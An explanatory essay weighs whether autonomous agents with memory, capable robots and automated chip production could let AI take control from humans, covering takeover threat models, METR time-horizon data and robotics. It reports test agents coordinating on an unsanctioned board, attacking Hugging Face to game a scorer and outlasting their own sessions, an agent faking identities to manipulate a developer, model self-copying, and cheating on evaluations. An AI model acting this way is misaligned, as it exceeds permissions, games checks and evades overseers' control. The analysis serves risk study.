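# Would autonomy, persistent memory, capable robots and automated AI production let AI take control from humans?

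## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Control means the power to decide what happens in the world and to stop or reverse what others do, so a takeover could leave every human being alive. Much of the debate is about whether and when machines will out-think people. One argument holds instead that AI systems are already clever enough to take control, or nearly so, and that people remain in charge because AI cannot yet maintain itself. People make its chips, wire and repair its data centres, keep its power stations running and give it most of its tasks.

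The argument is that AI could take control from humans once it could act alone for long periods with a lasting memory, operate robots that match human workers, and make more AI without human labour. Noah Smith, an American economics blogger, made the argument briefly around the start of March 2026, in an essay that Asia Times republished from his newsletter, Noahpinion. Smith bet that an AI with these abilities "could defeat humans and take control of Earth today". He allowed that he might be wrong about present systems, but doubted he would still be wrong three or four years later.

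Smith sorts the claim's four items under three letters, with autonomy and memory sharing the first. Autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. Persistent memory is information that the system keeps and can use across separate sessions. Pairing them makes sense because an AI that starts every session blank cannot carry out a year-long plan without someone telling it where it left off, and that person is then directing it. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, also links the two, expecting AI to overcome its lack of long-term memory and to act alone for increasingly long periods. Memory alone matters much less, since a chatbot can remember a user's birthday without controlling anything.

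### Smith's version

Smith had described the mechanism in February 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He imagined an AI running a fully automated supply chain, from mining and refining minerals to making chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. Such an AI would control its own reproduction, as humans have always controlled theirs, and could "safely dispense with humanity" without endangering its own future. Smith compares this to what European settlers did to Native American civilisation.

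Smith did not think this was close. Robotics was "still fairly rudimentary", so AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years. It would also need changes to its algorithms, including a long memory, before it could survive on its own. He expected that an AI advanced enough to manage all this would prefer peaceful coexistence, and he worried much more about a terrorist using AI to design viruses.

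Smith's February essay and March bet are compatible, though they can look like a change of mind. In February he thought AI lacked the capabilities, and in March he was judging what would follow if it had them.

Smith uses a comparison with animals to support the word "today" in the bet. He notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his pet rabbit can tell sounds apart more finely than he can, yet humans conquered the planet. An AI that is still worse than people at some mental tasks might therefore dominate them anyway. This answers anyone who thinks AI must first surpass humans at everything, but it is weaker support for the bet itself. The comparison doesn't show which abilities are enough for dominance, and it overlooks that people design, power and own AI systems, while chimpanzees never had that kind of control over humans.

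### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives a more precise version of the idea of an AI that controls its own reproduction. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and published the piece in January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls a set of AI systems and the physical equipment that sustains them self-sufficient if the systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The equipment consists of the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

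That is a demanding test. Just to stay powered, the systems would have to direct robots that repair and eventually replace power lines, generators and buildings. To multiply, they might at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their own code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to house the chips and find new power to run them. To keep growing, they would have to replace sources of material as these ran short, which would require discovering new science without any humans to help.

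Cotra prefers this milestone to "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, because people no longer agree on what AGI means. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball had argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, basically met that definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not, for instance, run a vending machine at a profit. She said AI agents still lacked, among other things, the ability to learn on the job and flexible long-term memory. But she did not find the dispute very interesting. Readers interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" differently. There is less room for interpretation in whether AI could keep itself running after everyone died, and people who agree that "AGI" has arrived may disagree wildly about that. Cotra thinks AI will more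 likely than not reach this milestone within ten years.

Her definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI systems could run power stations through robots, but companies had kept human crews. If the crews died, the systems might not build the robots in time, and then they would not count as self-sufficient despite having the skill. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar test the year before as a definition of AGI. Cotra says her test differs from a test of ability because it depends on deployment, which she considers an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks the milestone makes it clear that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

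She also expects a period in which machines do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody knows how easily machines could replace them.

### Survival, defeat, control and extinction

A self-sufficient AI can survive without people, which is easily confused with being able to conquer them. An AI's ability to survive without people, its ability to defeat them, its control over them and human extinction are four separate things, and each can occur without at least one of the others.

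An AI population that could survive without humans would not necessarily be able to take control from them. In Cotra's thought experiment, a plague kills the humans, and the question is whether the machines could keep going. Living humans could fight back by cutting cables, bombing data centres and sending in troops. A self-sufficient AI population might lose such a fight, or never start one.

An AI could also defeat humans without surviving itself. Smith gives an example in his February essay. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and AI may soon write all of that software. An AI that disabled it could starve people within weeks and bring down civilisation. If people were still running the power stations, the AI would fall too, leaving nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms. It defines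 control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Loss of control more usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. This also covers more than takeover, because it can happen gradually and without force.

Control does not require self-sufficiency either. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it firmly while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. In their discussion, whether AI could take over depends on how far that number falls. Once it is in the hundreds or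 low thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the ability to control people from actually controlling them. If AI systems came to run crucial military and economic systems, they would plausibly be able to control people, even if they never did. On some accounts of power, that ability alone amounts to domination. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales focuses on control that AI systems actually exercise, because that is the case most in doubt. The argument about the three capabilities is also most alarming when it is about exercised control.

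Killing every human is much harder than defeating humanity. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on how AI might kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he reports that they judged even launching all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Either event would leave humanity unable to mount organised resistance. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens, or a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, could conceivably cause extinction, but either method would be immensely hard to carry out.

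Self-sufficiency becomes a requirement here. Cotra argues that AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also be killing themselves. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. Vermeer's team reached a similar requirement for a different reason. After society collapsed, an AI would still have to hunt down isolated survivors, so it would have to keep operating without human support until it had finished, though not indefinitely.

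### The argument in numbered premises

Smith's bet is a single sentence, and several assumptions are folded into it. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems have the three capabilities: autonomy sustained by memory, robots that can do many different physical jobs as a human worker can, and AI production without human labour.
2. People deploy these capabilities together, on a large enough scale that the AI systems and their machines form one working whole.
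3. AI systems, rather than the companies and governments that own them, direct that whole.
4. Human resistance fails.
5. The AI systems want control, in the sense that they act to gain it and keep it.

If all five hold, AI takes control from humans. "Want" need not refer to a feeling. A system may pick actions that increase its power because power helps with some other task. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a machine needs neither consciousness nor hostility to cause a catastrophe.

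The model for a list like this is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe into premises and gave each a probability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones (those whose goals conflict with what their developers or users intend) that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans; (5) this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad shows that a critic can dispute almost any premise, for example by doubting the technological forecast, asking which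 kind of disempowerment would follow, or even denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, and the five above are best read the same way. The chance that all of them hold is then the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each premise had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. Other routes to takeover would add to the total risk.

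Smith's three lettered conditions all concern the means AI would need to take control. Two of Carlsmith's six premises concern what AI systems will aim at, and none mentions robots or mines. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, humanity will be disempowered. Smith's bet addresses only the first of those two conditions.

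Of the five premises, the three capabilities establish only the first, which restates them, and part of the second. Automated production cannot exist only as a laboratory demonstration, because a mine that runs without miners is already deployed. But autonomous agents and capable robots can exist for years as separate products, sold to different customers and never joined to the chain that makes chips. Cotra expects firms to join them as fast as they can, which is a reasonable forecast about business but needs a separate argument.

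The premise about who directs the machines is the easiest to miss. Smith's February essay goes straight from a chain that is "entirely automated" to an AI with full control over it. But automating the work need not end human direction, since the owner of a factory with no workers still decides what it makes. Autonomy brings automation closer to AI control, because an owner has fewer chances to correct a system that runs for months without direction, but a system that can work without instructions won't necessarily ignore them. Bales sets aside, as a separate case, a group of people who use AI to seize power over everyone else. They might use the same robots and factories, and most of humanity would then lose control without an AI takeover.

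The capabilities would make it harder for people to resist an AI takeover, but they don't guarantee that resistance would fail. Once machines do all the work, people can no longer cut off an AI's supply of chips or power by refusing to work, which is a serious loss of leverage. They may still have armies and AI systems of their own. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers a much more advanced stage, at which AI production would speed up if humans stopped taking part. She writes that by then every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and takeover would be trivial for AI systems "if they wanted to". Her confidence about the outcome rests partly on those militaries, which are not among Smith's three letters.

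Her last four words leave the fifth premise unsettled, and the three capabilities do not settle it. A robot's dexterity, for example, is no evidence about what the system operating it will pursue. Thorstad objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by any means: money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He argues that the leading arguments that AI would seek power do not show it would do so to the extreme degree that disempowering all of humanity would require.

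### Sufficient and necessary conditions

The claim that the three capabilities are together sufficient for AI to take control is easy to confuse with the claim that each is necessary. For example, gas and a lit match are together sufficient to light a stove burner, but the match is not necessary because a lighter would also work. The gas is necessary, though not sufficient by itself.

Smith's bet is that the three capabilities are sufficient, so AI could win if it had them. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the general form of that claim. They treat properties such as capability, autonomy, access to outside systems and persistence as important in combination, but as neither a universal checklist nor sufficient for catastrophe. They also insist that every step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence.

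Smith suggests that people who do not want to hand over the planet should think about restricting full autonomy, robots, or the full automation of AI production. Restricting any one of them would block the route he describes, but it would keep people in control only if AI could not take control another way. The bet provides no support for the claim that there is no other way. Cotra's view that AI could rule while people still did key physical jobs implies that fully automated production, at least, is not necessary for AI to take control. It is closer to being necessary for human extinction.

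## Can AI agents act alone for long periods, and what does memory add?

An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a task. The model reads its instructions and writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The software, called a scaffold, carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model is given. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next action. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

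This loop gives an agent its autonomy. A chatbot stops after each reply and waits for a person. The same model in a loop takes the result of its last action as its next input, and can go through hundreds of steps with nobody watching. People still set the task, pay for the computing and choose the limit.

### Three kinds of memory

The model usually stays the same from the first step to the last, so an agent can use at step fifty what it found out at step ten only if that information is in the text the model is reading.

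That text has a maximum length, called the context window. The model can use anything in the window word for word, including its instructions, files and failed attempts. On a long job the window fills up, and the scaffold has to drop older material or replace it with a summary, which may omit a detail that matters days later. The window's contents are also lost when the session ends.

Notes and records outside the model last longer. An agent can write to files, a database or a message board and search them in a later session. These records can grow far larger than any context window, and other agents can read them. But they only help if the agent wrote down the right information, looks for it at the right moment and loads it back into the context window. Any errors it wrote down persist too. Notes are also better at keeping facts than skills. Someone who takes over a job with a good handover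 file knows who the clients are but has not yet learned how to deal with them.

Changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, comes closest to how people learn a job, because the agent then has nothing to look up. However, training takes far more computation than writing a note, and developers cannot easily use it to store one particular event. It can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning are trying to let models keep learning from use without this damage. Developers normally decide when to retrain a model, so its weights usually stay the same even after an agent spends a week learning a company's software.

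In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that such weaknesses in learning and memory explained why agents succeeded less often on long, open-ended projects, even as they beat human experts at one-shot tasks. She did not think inadequate prompts or scaffolds were the only problem. She may well be right about the cause, but an incident six months later showed that shared notes can help agents get further on a project than her diagnosis might suggest.

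The kind of memory also affects human control, because people can read, copy and delete an agent's notes, but finding a plan in a model's weights is much harder. An AI that relied on notes to continue a year-long plan against people's wishes would have to store the plan where people might find it.

### Errors over many steps

Memory lets an agent continue a long plan, but the plan still fails if the agent makes too many mistakes. Suppose a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99% chance of success regardless of the others. The whole plan then has about a 37% chance of success (0.99^100). If each step has a 99.9% chance, the plan's chance rises to about 90%. A 1,000-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time at 99.9% per step. At 99%, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

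Small gains in reliability therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that fails on 1% of its steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing 693.

Agents rarely have to get every step right the first time, though. An agent writing a program, for example, can run tests and try again if they fail. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of the mistakes, and the agent redoes each rejected step until a result passes. Each step then ends with either a correct result or a mistake that the check missed. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being correct, the step ends correctly with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − *c*)).

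| Success per attempt | Mistakes caught | All 100 steps end correctly | All 1,000 steps end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | none | 90% | 37% |

A check that catches nine in ten mistakes helps about as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. Repeating the whole plan also helps, because an agent with a 37% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

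This calculation overestimates agents in two ways. First, it assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results. Retrying helps an agent recover from a slip, but it does little when the agent lacks the ability to do the task.

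The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes. A programmer can reset a test environment, but an agent that tries to gain power over people and fails cannot make them forget what they saw, and they may shut it down. Running many copies at once can partly make up for this, since for some jobs, such as finding a flaw in software, only one copy has to succeed. But copies of the same model are likely to get stuck in the same places.

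### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the curve is

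chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The result measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent also can't build up a long horizon from small jobs, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

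Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), come from tests with much longer tasks. The main figures, given in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling METR had measured for 2019 to 2025.

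The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and estimated the others. Human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too. In late November, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

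Cheating makes some of the numbers even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a sound measurement.

Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models have since passed 5 hours, which makes their recent progress look more impressive than the early part of the chart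 would suggest.

A 50% success rate is still a low standard for a plan that people might notice if it failed. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. As a rough estimate from the simple model of independent slips, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

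### Work that software cannot mark

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, and METR warns that ordinary jobs are messier. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the project could do, and the experienced worker's advantage is largely memory. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

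Developers can most easily train models on tasks that software can mark, such as coding and mathematics. METR's November tests included a few tasks that depend on judgement, to see how far progress on markable tasks carries over. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few judgement tasks to work out a reliable doubling time for them.

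Data from inside the companies also supports this. OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Naam used such data to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer.

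Naam's comparison is partly indirect because he does not have METR horizons for all the models and infers them from an index of benchmark scores. Some of the jobs employees give an agent may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The 80% standard also makes the gap look especially large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, so they can manage more than 16 minutes of work.

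The two OpenAI figures are consistent if task length is not the main reason agents fail at real work. If agents failed only through random slips, a 46% success rate at three hours would imply 80% at about 50 minutes. The 80% horizon is instead 16 minutes, so they also fail at many short tasks, perhaps because the instructions leave something out or the agent lacks background that an employee would have. Better memory might supply that background.

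A plan to take control from people would differ even more from METR's tasks. It would have no automatic scorer, its opponents would react to it, and the agent might not learn for months whether an early decision was a mistake. So a week-long horizon in software is weak evidence that an agent could carry out even a week of such a plan. Parts of the plan could be much easier, however. For example, an agent that tries to break into a computer system quickly finds out whether it worked.

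### The February 2026 assessment

The *International AI Safety Report*, the best-known official judgement on these questions, is already out of date in places. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts and published it in February. They thought that loss of control would probably require AI systems to carry out complex plans over long periods, and that agents could not yet do this. Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

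Bengio and colleagues separately assessed persistence, meaning an AI's ability to keep operating when people try to shut it down. This is different from persistent memory, and an AI could have either without the other. An AI might persist by copying itself to new hardware or by fighting off attempts to regain control. Researchers had seen such abilities only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. But models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The test results that Bengio and colleagues showed on this point came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were nearly a year old or older by then.

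The figures on task length went out of date fastest. In February, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that task length was doubling every seven months. The newer doubling time is about half that, although the newer task length, a working week at 50% success, is not directly comparable with half an hour done reliably. The claim that agents lose track and cannot adapt also needed revising by the summer.

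### What agents have done unasked

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they went ahead with it.

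The first message on the main board went up on the evening of 8 July, the attack began on the 11th, and activity declined over the next two days. For most of that time the agents kept several large projects going, divided up the work and changed their approach when something failed. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

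Their memory was mostly the message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that set up the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The successor then sent out hundreds of assignments. The project thus outlasted the agent that began it, without anyone retraining a model.

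The board also preserved a mistake. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce passing answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The first organiser passed this assumption on to its successor, and much of the activity on the board over the following days was aimed at getting around the supposed check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI never had such a check. The agents could keep a long project going but were poor at questioning its assumptions, which fits METR's results on judgement.

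The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to review over a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. The broad scale and dates are probably right, but detailed claims about which agents were organising others deserve more caution.

Even so, the attack is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal for days without human direction and can get into a real system nobody sent them to. It was not the only such case. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* mentions several in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during testing.

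The July attack is much weaker evidence of persistence in Bengio and colleagues' sense. OpenAI supplied the agents' computing power, and their campaign wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many ended together. New agents joined because OpenAI had launched more of them for the test. OpenAI had also started the organiser's successor on the same task, and that agent then found the board.

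AI agents have made some progress on one obstacle, identity checks. According to Axios, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities during an unusually permissive test and tried to manipulate a real software developer. It caused no known harm. Creating a fake identity online is still much easier than passing a cloud company's checks and then paying its bills every month.

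To survive independently, an AI would have to get its weights onto machines its developer does not control, keep them running, and do it again whenever someone shut a copy down. The risk of failure compounds as it does in any long plan, but this plan has no end. A copy with a 99.9% chance of surviving each day has about a 69% chance of lasting a year, and at 99% a day its chance is under 3%. A group of copies could last much longer if it made new ones faster than people removed the old ones, but every copy would still run on hardware that people power and repair.

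## What would robots have to do in place of people?

The people who keep AI's hardware running do many kinds of physical work. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres and keep the cooling systems working. Other workers maintain power stations and transmission lines, put up buildings, mine ores and lay cables. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee mentions some jobs that are easy to forget, such as climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

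Machines already do much of the repetitive work done in one place. The rest is hard to automate because it varies so much. Someone sent to fix a pump may not know what is wrong with it before arriving, and the next job may be a broken cable on a hillside. AI systems could take over this work with general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical jobs, including unfamiliar ones, as a human worker can. Otherwise they would need a very large number of specialised machines.

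*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. Most are specialised machines that repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars. They are fast and precise, but engineers have to build the surroundings to suit them. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fitting an unusual new assembly line into an existing car factory can cost four to six times as much as the robots. Factories also tend to keep a technician on site for every 12 to 20 robots. If that ratio held everywhere, 5 million robots would need roughly 250,000 to 420,000 technicians on duty.

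"Dark factories" run without lights because nobody works inside. In one Japanese plant, robots build a new robot every 80 seconds. But according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, such factories still schedule downtime so that a person can come in and make repairs.

Specialised automation therefore leaves repairs and unusual tasks to people. An AI could in principle have a separate machine for each of these, but few companies would engineer one for a job that comes up twice a year. A general-purpose robot could do many such jobs without a new machine for each. It wouldn't have to look human, though a humanoid shape is convenient where stairs, ladders and tools were built for human bodies.

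### Specialised machines paired with people

Lee expects specialised machines to stay cheaper than humanoids for most work. A simpler robot can often do 90% of a task, he says, and it lasts longer and is easier to repair. The company then needs a person only to carry a box of parts to it. Lee expects machines to reach the point of doing 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, and people to keep doing the rest for a long time.

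Lee's caution comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects repair work, reliability problems and thin profits, since he doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough.

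Driverless taxis have also been slow to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Nearly 40 years later, Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Waymo still relies on remote staff, who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and Brooks notes that gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks has a commercial interest in scepticism about humanoids, because he now has a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots.

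Shutting a car door is a good example of Lee's last 1%. It takes seconds and no skill, but somebody has to be there. Similarly, Lee argues that if AI needs the output of a mine in Chile and a robot can't do one of the jobs there, someone has to be at the mine. Suppose AI production depended on 50,000 sites, and each needed one person on duty at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the sites would need 210,000 people, even if robots did 99% of the work. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could keep a large AI population running with only thousands of people. Lee does not, largely because the remaining jobs are so spread out.

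Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining odd jobs. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first wrote separate programs for easy tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Later, training on very broad material produced models that could code, hold a conversation and write essays at around the same time. If physical skills arrive in the same way, nobody would have to automate the odd jobs one by one. The comparison is reasonable, but a language model can practise or fail at an essay almost for free, while a robot that fails at a repair may break the machine.

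### Software or bodies

Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist. Cotra and Lee agree that they are not yet very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra leans towards thinking that the control software is the bigger problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars, though she allows that the hands may also be inadequate. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful, and many would already be available for AI systems to operate.

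Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing, which is hard for people, is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. He also sees problems with battery life, durability and repair costs. He says a human body can work for decades, while a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

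Lee also suspects that some of the body's advantages come from biology. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Human fingers heal when cut, unlike steel ones. Cotra replies that AI might skip conventional robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out, but thinks it could take decades. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, whereas Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten.

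### How a model moves a robot

Robot developers increasingly use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motor commands. Developers often train one by having people operate a robot by remote control, repeating an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The network learns to imitate the movements that went with each set of images. Once trained, the network directs the robot to make a small movement, the cameras capture the result, and the network uses the new images to choose the next movement.

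Longer jobs also need a plan. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides the work between two models. If someone asks a humanoid to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, a reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements of the legs, arms and fingers. If a step fails, the reasoning model can trigger another attempt. The system can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller version can learn to operate an unfamiliar two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples, which matters if AI is to use whatever machines are available.

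Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster and more precise. The announcement shows that the system can do these tasks but gives no success rates.

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot. In September 2026, people began connecting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to robot arms. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image with a cheap arm, on its fifth iteration. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 explains in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that Astra uses the camera images to select where the robot's hand should go. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles that will put it there, which is called inverse kinematics.

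Astra needs that help partly because it is slow. When experimenters had it directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds. Large models therefore still need faster controllers to handle balance and other quick reactions.

### Success rates in 2026

Astra's results depended heavily on the task. 机器之心 reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Dropping a block into a bowl leaves room for error, while a puzzle piece has to line up closely with its slot, and the robot has to respond to the contact if the piece is misaligned.

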